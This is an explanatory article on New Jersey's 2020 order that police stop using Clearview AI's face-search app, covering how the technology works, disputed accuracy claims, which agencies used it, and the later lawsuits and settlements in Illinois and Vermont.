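# New Jersey's January 2020 order that police stop using Clearview AI

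## What Clearview AI sold and who controls the police in New Jersey

On 24 January 2020 Gurbir Grewal, the attorney general of New Jersey, told the state's police to stop using Clearview AI, an app that identifies people by comparing a photo of a face with billions of photos copied from the web. Six days earlier The New York Times had published an investigation of the app's maker, which had stayed out of public view. The Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI defends use of its controversial technology* (2020) describes Grewal's order as a suspension until further notice.

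Clearview AI is the name of both the company and its app. Hoan Ton-That, a programmer who grew up in Australia, founded the company with Richard Schwartz, an aide to Rudy Giuliani when Giuliani was mayor of New York. By January 2020 they had raised $7 million from investors, ID Tech Wire reported, and were selling mainly to the police.

### How a face search works

A face search compares one unknown face with a large set of photos to find possible matches. Engineers call this one-to-many facial recognition, to distinguish it from the one-to-one check a phone uses to confirm that the user is its owner.

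The detective picks the clearest picture of the face, often a still from a shop or bank camera. Software then turns the face into a list of numbers. Older systems built that list from measurements chosen by programmers, such as the distance between the eyes. Newer ones use neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. As Ton-That explained in PBS's *Clearview AI CEO Defends Facial Recognition Software* (2020), engineers give the network perhaps a thousand photos of the same person, from different angles, with and without a beard or glasses, and it learns which features stay the same. Two photos of one person should then produce more similar numbers than photos of two strangers.

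Clearview had already processed the photos in its database the same way, so a search compares the new list of numbers with the stored lists and returns the photos with the closest lists, each with a link to the web page where it appeared. Kashmir Hill, the Times reporter who wrote the investigation, said in a talk published by UVA Law that the most likely matches appear at the top and the lookalikes at the bottom. Hill has demonstrated this kind of search to audiences on PimEyes, a similar service that anyone can use. Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) describes one demonstration in which she uploaded a photo of herself and got back more than a dozen others, all of her.

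Clearview has stressed that its app does not attach names to faces. Its lawyer, Tor Ekeland (2020), wrote to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts that the app supplies only the web address of a photo, which an investigator must follow up and confirm. That is accurate, but the address often belongs to a social media profile. Hill pointed out in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology* that the profile may give the person's name and friends and possibly where they live.

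The numbers measure only resemblance, so the top result may not be the right person. If the man on the bank's camera is not in the database, the closest face belongs to somebody else, and the software will still return it unless the operator has set a minimum score. Police are therefore supposed to treat a match as an investigative lead, a possible identification that they must confirm with other evidence before acting on it. Ton-That also told PBS that a match was the beginning of an investigation and that police had to back it up.

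Two cases that Hill described on Fresh Air show why that second step matters. In the first, an officer of the US Department of Homeland Security had a photo of a man abusing a child but didn't know who or where he was. Clearview found the man in the background of a stranger's Instagram picture, standing behind a counter of workout supplements at a bodybuilding convention in Las Vegas. The officer called the supplements company, traced the man's name from there, and arrested him. In the second, police in Louisiana ran a camera still of a man buying designer purses with a stolen card, and Clearview matched it to Randall Reed, who lived in Atlanta and had never been to Louisiana. Reed spent a week in jail before his lawyers compared the footage with his face and the charges were dropped. Ton-That had told PBS in February 2020, before Reed's arrest, that nobody had been wrongfully arrested through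 the tool. By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests had been linked to facial recognition tools from any company, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

### Mugshots, licence photos and the scraped web

Police had run face searches for years before Clearview. Hill said in the UVA Law talk that their tools were mostly state-run and searched mugshots or driver's licence photos. People were added to these databases when they were arrested or applied for a licence. The state held the photos, each with an official record of whose it was.

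Clearview built its database by scraping, or automatically copying in bulk, photos from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Venmo and LinkedIn, and from news sites, employment sites and mugshot collections. People could be in the database without having been arrested or having applied for anything. They could be included even if they had never posted a photo, because the software also indexes faces in the background of other people's photos. Several of the platforms demanded that Clearview stop scraping them.

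A detective in Gainesville, Florida, told Hill about a stack of unsolved cases with photos from cash machines and bank counters, none of which had produced a result in Florida's own system. When he ran them through Clearview, he got many matches. A larger database is more likely to include the person in the picture, but it also includes more strangers who look like that person. Early users, in their enthusiasm, did not take these lookalikes into account.

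In January 2020 the database held about 3 billion images. By January 2024 it had passed 40 billion, according to *Clearview AI founder Hoan Ton-That on weathering a global regulatory storm* (Swift, Panichi and Cropp, 2024). FedScoop reported that a February 2026 contract with the US border agency promised access to more than 60 billion. The latest figure, from the company profile in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, is more than 70 billion. All of these are the company's own counts of photos, not people, and a search that Ton-That ran on Hill returned about 160 photos of her.

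### What the Times investigation revealed

Hill's work began in the autumn of 2019, when a researcher who collects public records sent her a 26-page file from the Atlanta police. The file contained a confidential legal memo by Paul Clement, solicitor general under George W. Bush, assuring police that they could use Clearview legally. The company did not want to talk. Its website described its business only as "artificial intelligence for a better world", and when Hill walked to the address it gave, a few blocks from her office, there was no such building.

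The article of 18 January 2020 made public the scale of the scraping and the number of police users. According to the summary in Nextgov's *Senator Demands Answers on Facial Recognition Tool* (2020), more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used the app in the past year, on cases ranging from shoplifting and credit card fraud to murder and the sexual exploitation of children. Not all of them were paying customers. Ekeland told Markey that hundreds of agencies used the app "either on a paid basis or as unpaid trial users", and he declined to name any.

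The app spread through free trials. The Gainesville detective had read about Clearview on an email list for investigators of financial crime, where someone described it as a Google for faces, and signed up for 30 free days. Pixel Envy's *The Facial Recognition Pandora's Box Has Been Opened. Now What?* quotes a later article in which Hill wrote that anyone with an email address linked to law enforcement could do the same. After the trial, Clearview offered a cheap annual licence. Because detectives could start searching without a purchase order, a New Jersey police chief, let alone the state's attorney general, could not learn from spending records who was using the app.

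Clearview could also see whom the police were searching for and decide whether they would find that person. Because the company would not speak to her, Hill asked officers to run her photo and show her the results. They agreed, then stopped replying. She eventually found out that Clearview had put an alert on her face. When an officer uploaded her picture, the company got a notification and called the officer to say to stop talking to her. For a while, it also blocked her face from returning any results.

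Clearview's answers on this point were weak. Ekeland wrote that company policy was not to open a client's search history unless the client asked or the company needed to enforce its terms of service. Such a policy works only if the company intends to follow it, and the exception is broad. When PBS asked Ton-That whether Clearview could see what every department was searching for, he replied that supervisors in each department could see their own officers' searches, which did not answer the question. Some controls later tightened. In *AI Insight Forum*, a November 2023 statement to US senators, Ton-That (2023) described a form on which officers must enter a case number and a reason before each search.

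### How accurate was it?

Clearview told police that its app was extremely accurate, and its main support for this was a test it had arranged itself. The test, in October 2019, ran headshots of 834 politicians through the app, covering all 535 members of Congress and the legislators of California and Texas. Clearview AI (2019) reported a correct match for every one of them, rated the app "100% accurate", and reported no difference between racial groups. The company credited the finding to an "Independent Review Panel" and said the method was basically that of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

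The ACLU had tested Amazon's Rekognition software on members of Congress in July 2018. It searched for them in a database of arrest photos and counted the false matches. The software wrongly identified 28 members as people who had been arrested, a disproportionate number of them people of colour. Clearview searched for politicians in its own scraped database, which by the company's own account already contained their pictures. The ACLU's test therefore measured how often the software matches someone who is not in the database, while Clearview's measured how often it finds someone who is. The ACLU's *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn't Make Your Face Surveillance Product* (2020) makes this its central objection, and adds that results from tidy headshots are little guide to how the software performs on images taken in poor light with bad cameras.

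Ton-That told BuzzFeed News that Clearview's test was harder than the ACLU's. Clearview's database held 2.8 billion images at the time, 112,000 times as many as the roughly 25,000 in the ACLU's. Picking the right face out of billions is harder than picking it out of thousands, but politicians are probably among the easiest people to find on the web, and a perfect score on them does not show how the app performs on a suspect who has no photos online. Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told BuzzFeed News that the ACLU's method was good enough to expose a fault in a product, but not to certify that a product works. Markey (2020) complained that Clearview had said nothing about the panel's qualifications, and cited reporting that none of its members appeared to have any expertise in facial recognition.

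Independent testing came only after the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, runs a continuing trial of algorithms that companies submit. In November 2021, Clearview AI's algorithm ranked second in one category of the one-to-many tests, which compare one face against many, and in the top ten in several others, including all three that use mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing*. Clearview AI said in a press release that it scored 99.85 per cent on a set of 12 million mugshots, or about 15 misses in 10,000 searches.

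So the algorithm is good, and anyone who guessed in 2020 that it was a sham was wrong. But NIST tested it in what it calls investigation mode, in which the software puts forward its best candidates without having to meet a minimum score. The 99.85 per cent is the share of searches that ranked the right person first when that person was in the set, so it doesn't answer the ACLU's question about people who are absent. The photos were also easy to match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) had already cautioned that the low error rates in its trials came mostly from excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. Ton-That nevertheless told Swift and colleagues in 2024 that the app identifies a person correctly 99.85 per cent of the time, although that result came from mugshots rather than from stills from a shop camera searched against tens of billions of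 scraped pictures.

Reports from police were mixed. Unlike the Gainesville detective, several departments tried the app and gave up on it. *Face Recognition Is Far from the Sci-Fi Super-Tool Its Sellers Claim*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes one department whose employee tested the app on consenting colleagues in February 2020 and found it "very inaccurate". None of these reports included numbers, so in January 2020 officials had no independent figure for how often Clearview identified the wrong person.

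### The attorney general's power over the police

New Jersey's attorney general can set formal statewide policy for police by issuing law enforcement directives. These bind all 38,000 state, county and local officers, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Policing Reform*. The legislature does not vote on the directives.

The attorney general has the most control over the State Police, the Division of Criminal Justice and the Juvenile Justice Commission, which the office supervises directly. Most other policing is local. Each of the 21 county prosecutors is the chief law enforcement officer of a county and works under the attorney general's supervision, so instructing them is a practical way to reach every town's police department.

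Grewal had used this power to issue at least six directives on policing by the end of 2019. A November 2018 directive limited the help that officers could voluntarily give federal immigration authorities and banned agreements that deputise local police for immigration work. A December 2019 directive required prosecutors to promptly disclose any evidence that favoured the accused, including evidence that could discredit a government witness.

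It is harder to establish how much face search New Jersey's police were already doing, with Clearview or any other system. Haskins's *A US Senator Wants To Know Which Federal Authorities Are Using Clearview* reported that the borough of South Plainfield had a contract with the company. Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology's *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 national survey based on public records requests, did not confirm a face search system at any New Jersey agency. The State Police had no relevant records and the police in Newark, the state's largest city, never replied, so the survey can't rule out that police in the state were running face searches. Its only other evidence is that in June 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FBI was negotiating to search New Jersey's licence photos, then withdrew the statement at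 the FBI's request.

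## The order, the promotional video and Clearview's response

### Operation Open Door

Between 23 and 28 October 2019, police in Somerset County, in central New Jersey, arrested 19 men who thought they had arranged to meet children. Undercover officers had posed as underage girls and boys on social media. According to CBS News' *19 Alleged Child Predators Arrested In Undercover Operation In New Jersey*, the men contacted the officers and agreed to come to a house for sex when nobody else would be home. In most of the conversations the officer claimed to be 14, and one man believed he was talking to a 12-year-old. Police arrested most of the men as they arrived. CBS News reported one house, while the radio station New Jersey 101.5 (2019) reported several addresses. Prosecutors charged most of the men with luring and attempted child endangerment.

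The Somerset County Prosecutor's Office led the sting, called Operation Open Door, with help from local, state and federal agencies, according to the Franklin Reporter & Advocate's *Four Township Men Among 19 Snagged In ‘Operation Open Door’*. Grewal announced the arrests at the office in Somerville on 31 October. He told parents that predators who once stalked playgrounds now "lurk on social media". The same day, state officials launched a programme to teach children to protect their personal data online.

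Neither CBS News nor New Jersey 101.5 mentioned facial recognition in its report. The officers hardly needed it to make an arrest, because the suspects came to the door. If they had only a man's profile picture, a face search could have helped them identify him before he arrived.

### The video

Clearview put clips of Grewal into a promotional video on its website. According to Haskins and Mac of BuzzFeed News, the company claimed in the video that a New Jersey police department had used its app in the sting. Grewal acknowledged that police had used Clearview, but to identify only one of the 19 suspects. Haskins and Mac did not name the man or the agency that ran the search.

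Clearview also took credit in the video for a terrorism case in which a man allegedly left rice cookers that looked like bombs in a New York subway station in August 2019. Clearview had advertised its part in the case in a November email to police in all 50 states, saying that a search had linked the suspect's photo to an online profile with his name in under five seconds. The New York Police Department (NYPD) told BuzzFeed News that it had not used Clearview to identify him. Its officers had compared a still from a surveillance video with arrest photos that the department lawfully held.

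Ton-That first said that "multiple agencies" had used Clearview to identify the man. After the New York City branch of the state police and the city's transit authority denied involvement, he said it was a federal agency, which he did not name. Clearview had also boasted of helping the NYPD catch suspects in an assault outside a Brooklyn bar and a groping on the subway. Ton-That conceded that in those cases the company had run the photos itself and sent in tips that did not mention Clearview.

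The NYPD's statements on Clearview are not fully reliable, because the department had played down its dealings with the company. It told BuzzFeed News in January 2020 that it had "no institutional relationship" with Clearview, but BuzzFeed News later reported on emails and contracts showing an authorised trial from December 2018 to March 2019. The Legal Aid Society, which went to court for those records, counted about 50 members of the department with access to the app or an account. The department was more specific in its denial about the rice cookers, though. It explained how officers had found the man, and Ton-That offered no agency that would back his version.

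### The letter and the order

On Friday 24 January 2020 Grewal wrote to Clearview about the video and, separately, told New Jersey's prosecutors that police must stop using the app. The two actions had different targets and grounds, though news reports tended to treat them as one.

In a cease-and-desist letter, Grewal told Clearview to stop using the clips of him and alleged that using his image without permission broke state and federal advertising and copyright laws. Such a letter demands that the recipient stop an allegedly unlawful act, but it is not a court order. Twitter had also sent Clearview a letter that week, demanding that it stop scraping the site and delete what it had collected. Haskins and Mac report no such demand from Grewal. His complaint was about an advertisement, and Clearview could satisfy it without deleting any faces from its database. The video came off the website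 the same day.

Grewal's office described the instruction to prosecutors mildly. Biometric Update's *New Jersey law enforcement blocked from using facial recognition tech* quotes an email from Sharon Lauchaire, the office's director of communications, who wrote that Grewal had "asked" all law enforcement agencies in the state to stop using Clearview "until we get a better handle on the situation". She added that the office had sent "this request" to the 21 county prosecutors and asked them to share it with the police departments in their counties.

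Others used stronger words. Karp (2020), in *Will Others Follow NJ's Lead In Banning Facial Recognition App?*, wrote that Grewal had told prosecutors to stop immediately, and called this a ban. The ACLU of New Jersey (ACLU-NJ) called it a moratorium. Nelson, in *NJ lawmakers debate cops’ use of facial-recognition tech*, wrote that Grewal had "ordered" police to stop. Of these terms, "moratorium" best describes the halt's intended length, because Lauchaire tied the halt to the office finding out more and gave no end date.

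It is less clear how binding the order was. Neither Lauchaire's email nor any of these reports cites a formal law enforcement directive. Two years later the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, sent the attorney general's office comments on facial recognition. EPIC (2022) wrote that the office had "instructed" police to halt their use of Clearview, and cited a newspaper article as its authority. Lawyers writing to the office that issued a directive would normally cite the directive itself, so Grewal probably never issued a numbered one, although this is not proof.

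The request may have had nearly the same effect as an order, since county prosecutors are unlikely to treat a request from the official who supervises them as optional. Compliance was less certain among local police. The 21 county offices had to pass the instruction on to every local department, where officers could have signed up for free trials without their chief's knowledge.

### The office's reasons

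The attorney general's office told Karp that there were "serious questions about the company's practices regarding data privacy and cybersecurity". The privacy question came from the scraped database. On cybersecurity, the Times investigation had pointed out that police were uploading sensitive photos to the servers of a company whose ability to protect them was untested. *The secretive company that might end privacy as we know it*, the version syndicated in Gulf News, reported that some officials had not realised Clearview kept the photos.

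In these statements the office did not mention wrong matches or racial bias, which were central to the ACLU-NJ's case against the technology. It did not object to face searches as such, and told Karp that it was "not foreclosing" the future use of facial recognition or of any particular product, so police might later be allowed to use Clearview again. It would first need "a sound understanding" of how a company worked and of any privacy problems with its technology. Grewal likewise told CBS that he was "not categorically opposed to facial recognition technology". The State Police and the Motor Vehicle Commission, which according to Nelson already used facial recognition, could keep using any system other than Clearview's.

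Grewal also told CBS that he had not known police in the state were using Clearview until the Times reported it, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI CEO claims First Amendment protects scraping of public biometric data*. If so, he announced the Open Door arrests in October without knowing that the app had helped identify one of the men.

His office therefore had to begin its review by identifying the users. Nelson reported that in early February officials were still assembling a list of departments, and that they told state legislators they were also writing rules for police use of facial recognition in general.

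### Who in New Jersey had used Clearview?

Clifton, a city in northern New Jersey, was the best-known user. According to the Times investigation, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2020), Clifton's police used a free trial to identify shoplifters, an Apple Store thief, and a bystander who had punched a man making threats with a knife.

Sources disagree on whether Clifton ever went beyond the trial. Haskins and Mac found Clifton and the township of Livingston in a database of government contracts, and wrote that both police departments had signed contracts with Clearview. A Clifton spokesman told Nelson that the department had used the free trial briefly and had not paid for a subscription. Martinez (2019), in *Clifton NJ*, had asked the city for its records on Clearview. The clerk released some but blacked out a section, saying it concerned an ongoing criminal investigation. The redaction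 suggests that Clearview had come up in an active case in Clifton, but it does not show that the city bought anything.

Livingston's records show that a "contract" could be no more than a purchase order. When Haskins (2020), in *Livingston, Clearview (Township Of Livingston Clerk’s Office)*, asked for everything the township held, the clerk's office sent a purchase order, an invoice and an email from Richard Schwartz, Clearview's co-founder. It had no record of a contract, no policy on using the app, which searches billions of faces, no training material and no assessment of the effect on privacy. Clifton's entry in the database may also have come from a purchase order, perhaps one that the city never paid, which would reconcile the two accounts. This is only a guess, as the published evidence confirms that Clifton had a free trial but not that it made a purchase. South Plainfield's police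 department also had a reported contract.

Accounts also conflict on which office used Clearview in the sting. Nelson reported that the Bergen County Prosecutor's Office had used it in one investigation of suspected child predators, which relied mainly on undercover officers. This sounds like Open Door, but Somerset's prosecutor led that operation. Bergen's office may have run the search for Somerset, or Nelson may have been describing a different sting. In April 2019 Grewal had announced 16 arrests in an undercover operation by his own office, Bergen's prosecutor, the State Police and a task force on internet crimes against children (New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, *AG Grewal Announces Arrests of 16 Men in “Operation Home Alone”*, 2019). Some officers already had Clearview by then, as the Indiana State Police had started trying it that February.

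Either explanation is plausible. New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *16 Men Were Arrested in 2019 Undercover Operation Targeting Child Predators* shows that members of the same task force worked on both stings, so Bergen's investigators could easily have helped with Somerset's. The Somerset County Sheriff's Office replied to Haskins (2020), in *Somerset County, Clearview*, that it did not use Clearview, but the sheriff's office is separate from the prosecutor's.

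In 2021, BuzzFeed News published a table of 1,803 public agencies whose employees had apparently run at least one Clearview search by February 2020. The data, which came from a confidential source, showed more than 7,800 searches by the Bergen County Sheriff's Office, the largest figure reported for New Jersey. Among the police departments that BuzzFeed News named, only the NYPD had run more, at over 11,000. A spokesperson for the Bergen sheriff denied that the office used Clearview.

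There are reasons to doubt both the figure and the denial. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data, and BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* warns that it contained misspelled names and agencies listed in the wrong state. Some searches were only tests. But 69 organisations told BuzzFeed News that their employees had not used Clearview, then checked and found that they had. Police in Tacoma, Washington, discovered an officer who had run nearly 800 searches on a free trial. Bergen's figure is ten times that, which would be harder to overlook, so either the data is badly wrong about Bergen or somebody in the sheriff's office was searching on a scale that its spokesperson did not know about or would not admit.

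BuzzFeed News also found in the data that people at the New Jersey attorney general's office had tried the app. It gave no dates for their searches. Since the data runs from 2018 to February 2020, the searches may all have come before the order.

### Clearview's response

Clearview was conciliatory toward Grewal. Its lawyer, Ekeland, said in a statement quoted by Nelson that the company was in contact with the attorney general's office and looked forward to answering its questions. Ton-That soon argued on television that the First Amendment protected the scraping, but he was replying to Google and Twitter.

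In a blog post on 23 January, the day before the order, Clearview said that its technology came with "strict guidelines and safeguards" and that it had rejected a public version, even though many people had advised that this would make more money. On 27 January it posted a code of conduct that let users search only for law enforcement or security purposes that their employer had authorised, and required police to get a supervisor's permission to open an account.

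Haskins and Mac compared these promises with emails that Clearview had sent to the police in Green Bay, Wisconsin. In November 2019 a company representative suggested that a lieutenant try the app on a selfie, then on friends, family or a celebrity such as George Clooney. "So feel free to run wild with your searches," the representative wrote. In September the company had told Green Bay's officers to invite as many colleagues as they liked and promised each of them an immediate demonstration account, with no requirement to involve a supervisor. The city later agreed to buy a $3,000 licence. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology told the reporters that it was inconsistent to advertise safeguards while recommending that police use the tool on friends and family.

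Both emails predated the code of conduct, so Clearview may have changed its practices after they were sent. But the January blog post described the safeguards as already in place. BuzzFeed News later established from other emails that, although the code was already on its website, Clearview began requiring a superior's approval for free trials, and an administrator to monitor them, only after March 2020.

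David Scalzo, whose firm Kirenaga Partners was an early investor in Clearview, also undercut the company's message. He said on a podcast on 25 January that more than a thousand agencies were using the app, when the company's figure was about 600, and that the best thing to do was to "get this technology out to everyone".

### Reactions to the order

The ACLU-NJ called the order "unequivocally good news" and Clearview's software "chilling" and "unregulated". It argued mainly that facial recognition tends to misidentify women, non-binary people and people of colour, which puts them at greater risk of being suspected of somebody else's crime.

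Fight for the Future, a group campaigning to ban facial recognition across the United States, wanted to go much further than Grewal. Its director, Evan Greer, told Karp that Clearview was "just the tip of the iceberg" and that lawmakers had to ban police and government agencies from using such software. If Greer is right, Grewal's order left most of the problem in place, because it halted only one company's app and the State Police kept another system.

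Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the order "a productive first step in a conversation". He thought governments should hold off on facial recognition until the public had decided whether it trusted them to use it only for good purposes "for the rest of time". In the Times investigation, he had imagined an officer using Clearview to stalk potential romantic partners, and a foreign government using it to find material for blackmail. This objection gets stronger as the software improves. Goldman also thought it "possible, but improbable" that anyone could have scraped millions of photos without breaking the law.

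Jorge Campos gave the fullest defence of the tool. He was a chief inspector in the Gainesville police, the Florida department where a detective had found many matches in his unsolved cases. Campos told Karp that critics were having "knee-jerk reactions". His department had run more than 2,000 searches since September 2019 under a one-year, $10,000 contract, and had closed "many" cases, though he gave no number. Clearview had identified victims as well as suspects. Only 13 officers had access. The system logged every search with the reason for it, and the department audited the logs each quarter and sent the results to the state.

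Campos added that only 5 to 8 per cent of the searches, or roughly 100 to 160, had produced a match from social media. Most matches came from booking photos and other government pictures. He meant this to be reassuring, and it does suggest that officers seldom identified people from their social media photos. It also weakens the case for scraping social media. Clearview's database covers the whole country, unlike most police systems, so much of the benefit to Gainesville may have come from other states' mugshots, which police could search without anyone copying photos from Facebook.

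The controls Campos described were Gainesville's own, and they did not guarantee that a defendant would learn of the search. In November 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a Gainesville officer whether to name Clearview in reports or "keep it vague". According to emails that BuzzFeed News obtained, the Gainesville officer replied that naming it would not be totally wrong, but that the report could use the more general phrase "through the use of investigative techniques".

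## Action against Clearview by companies, courts and other governments

### The platforms' letters

In the few weeks after Twitter's letter of January 2020, Google, YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and the payment app Venmo also sent Clearview cease-and-desist letters telling it to stop copying photos from their sites. The letters accused Clearview of breaking the sites' terms of service. The Next Web's *Facial recognition company CEO says he doesn’t need permission* (2020) mistakenly calls them lawsuits. A year later, BuzzFeed News asked Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Twitter whether they planned to go further, and all four declined to say. Clearview's database has since grown more than twentyfold, so the letters did not stop the scraping.

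Ton-That responded on CBS on 5 February 2020 that he had a First Amendment right to collect public photos. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it might help Clearview against a state's privacy law, but it was an odd reply to Google, a private company enforcing the rules of its own website. The Next Web wrongly objected that companies have no constitutional rights. US courts protect speech by companies as well as by people.

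*hiQ v. LinkedIn* gave Clearview a stronger argument. hiQ Labs, a small analytics firm, copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit. LinkedIn told it to stop, hiQ sued, and in September 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that LinkedIn could not block the firm while the case went on. The judges thought the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids entering a computer "without authorization", probably did not cover pages that anyone can open without a password. The ruling took away the platforms' most threatening claim only months before they wrote to Clearview. They could still sue for breach of their terms, and LinkedIn beat hiQ on that ground in 2022, five years after the dispute began. But a contract claim is harder to bring against a scraper that never logged in and so arguably never agreed to any terms.

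Apple removed Clearview's app in late February 2020, Fortune reported, because Clearview had distributed it through a programme meant for businesses that supply apps to their own staff. The removal made the app harder to get on an iPhone, but did not delete any photos from Clearview's database.

### What Congress and reporters found out

Senator Markey sent Ton-That his first list of questions on 23 January 2020, the day before Grewal's order. A single senator cannot force a private company to answer, and Clearview would not name its customers, but their names became public through a theft and a leak.

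On 26 February Clearview confirmed to Fortune that hackers had stolen its entire client list. The list reportedly covered 2,200 law enforcement agencies, along with Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Department of Justice. Clients had also included Walmart and the National Basketball Association, although Clearview had presented itself as a tool for the police.

The theft came a month after Grewal's office gave cybersecurity as a reason for the order. In a letter to the House science committee, Ekeland (2020) wrote that the thieves obtained only the names of client organisations and the number of accounts and searches each had. He called cybersecurity "a top priority" but acknowledged that no outside body had assessed the company's practices against any standard. He also wrote that "thousands" of agencies had used the app, more than the 600 or so reported in January.

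The leaked table that BuzzFeed News published in 2021 covered 1,803 agencies and nearly 340,000 searches by people in every state except Vermont. When reporters contacted the agencies, 337 confirmed that employees had used or tested the app, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not respond, so most of the table remains unconfirmed. Since some of the searches were tests, the table is better evidence of how far the free trials spread than of how often police used Clearview in real investigations.

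Some agencies acted after reporters contacted them. The Los Angeles Police Department found that more than 25 of its officers had run about 475 searches without authorisation, and it banned commercial facial recognition. The case of Alameda, California, is more relevant to New Jersey because a ban there evidently did not reach every officer with a free account. Alameda's elected leaders voted to ban facial recognition in December 2019, but police kept using Clearview until at least February 2020 without city officials' knowledge.

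BuzzFeed News also had a source run more than 30 searches, including some on computer-generated faces, for which any match had to be false. Two of these, for a woman and a girl of colour, returned photos of real people, while the artificial white faces produced no false matches. The sample is far too small to give an error rate or establish racial bias, but it confirms that the app could return a stranger's photo when the right person was not in its database.

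In November 2023, almost four years after his first letter, Markey (2023) sent Ton-That another. He again asked Clearview to identify its clients, requested any tests on the poor-quality images that police actually use, and cited reports that police in Indiana had obtained arrest warrants based on Clearview results alone.

### Illinois

Illinois residents could sue Clearview under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), a remedy that people in New Jersey lacked. BIPA requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's face data, and Clearview had asked nobody for consent. Residents can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Texas and Washington have similar laws, but residents there cannot sue under them, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Facial Recognition and Legal Boundaries* (2025).

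The ACLU sued Clearview under BIPA in May 2020 and settled two years later. Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with BIPA, and had to let Illinois residents opt out of searches. It also agreed not to sell to Illinois's state and local agencies, including the police, for five years. The settlement mattered well beyond Illinois because it put Clearview under what Markey called a "binding obligation" to stop giving officers free trials without their employers' knowledge or approval. The app had spread in New Jersey through such trials.

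This settlement is the most effective action anyone has taken against Clearview in the United States, because it closed off the private market. Hamilton (2026) wrote in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the appeal over a separate class action, that since the ACLU settlement at the latest, Clearview's only customers had been government agencies and their contractors. But the settlement left the company free to keep scraping and to sell to police in the other 49 states.

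The class action combined eleven lawsuits from Illinois and New York and sought money for everyone in the database. Its main obstacle was that Clearview could not pay. Illinois has more than 12 million residents, so paying each of them $1,000 would cost the company over $12 billion. Its estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million. The retired judge who mediated the talks said that Clearview could not pay even tens of millions.

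So the lawyers negotiated for a share of the company. The class would receive the value of a 23 per cent stake, worth about $52 million on that estimate, if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. Otherwise, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the class's rights or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue since the deal's final approval. After the lawyers and named plaintiffs were paid, the class would have had about $31 million, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview fights to give away 23% of facial recognition business*. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, called this new kind of deal a "future stakes settlement".

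None of the eight original class representatives would agree to the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did. New Jersey was among the 22 states whose attorneys general opposed the deal in the district court, according to Biometric Update's *AGs from 22 states and DC oppose Clearview’s biometric data privacy settlement*. They objected that a stake in Clearview would be worth nothing if the company failed, and that Clearview would not have to change how it worked. The judge approved the settlement anyway in March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that a coalition of states argued on appeal that if the court would not stop Clearview from using people's faces, it should at least require a nationwide opt-out.

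Two class members who brought the appeal argued that people who had sued Clearview over an invasion of privacy would profit from its growth.

On 13 July 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the settlement because of how the lawyers had divided the money, not for any of these reasons. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everybody else one. All the representatives who approved this split came from those four states. Nobody had negotiated solely for the people getting one share, who included nearly everyone in New Jersey. Hamilton wrote that the class could fairly settle for a stake, because the likely alternative was bankruptcy. He also wrote that it could fairly settle without an injunction, because Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model and the ACLU had already won the most obtainable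 restrictions.

The case is now back in the district court. No new settlement has been announced, and the class has not been paid. The ruling was a narrow defeat for Clearview, because the judge could still approve a similar deal after examining the company's finances more closely, if the people in the other states get their own representative and lawyer. Hamilton noted that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated.

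### Vermont and New Jersey compared

In the spring of 2020, Vermont's attorney general, T.J. Donovan, sued Clearview under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that it had collected Vermonters' photos, including children's, and sold access to them elsewhere. VTDigger (2020) reported that he sued even though his office knew of no police in Vermont using the app.

In September 2020 Judge Helen Toor allowed Vermont's suit to proceed, rejecting Clearview's First Amendment defence and its claim to immunity under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. She dismissed one claim, about the fraudulent acquisition of data, according to MediaPost's *Vermont Can Proceed With Lawsuit Against Clearview Over Facial Recognition*. Clearview's argument that Donovan had filed in the wrong county failed at first, but a court later dismissed the case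 on that ground, without deciding whether Clearview had broken the law.

Donovan's successor, Charity Clark, therefore refiled the suit in April 2025 in Washington County, where the attorney general officially resides (Vermont Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI*, 2025). She asked for an order to delete the data, restitution for consumers and civil penalties. In December, Judge Daniel Richardson dismissed that suit too, leaving the state with none of these remedies after more than five years of litigation. He ruled that a Vermont court had no power over Clearview, writing that the company "conducts no substantial business in Vermont and never has", as quoted by VTDigger.

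Grewal's route was quicker because he could order police to stop using Clearview immediately, without proving that the company had broken any law. But he could command only New Jersey's officers. The state's residents' faces stayed in the database, where police from other states and federal agents could still search for them. Vermont was trying to get its residents removed from the database, which would have protected them from searches by any Clearview customer.

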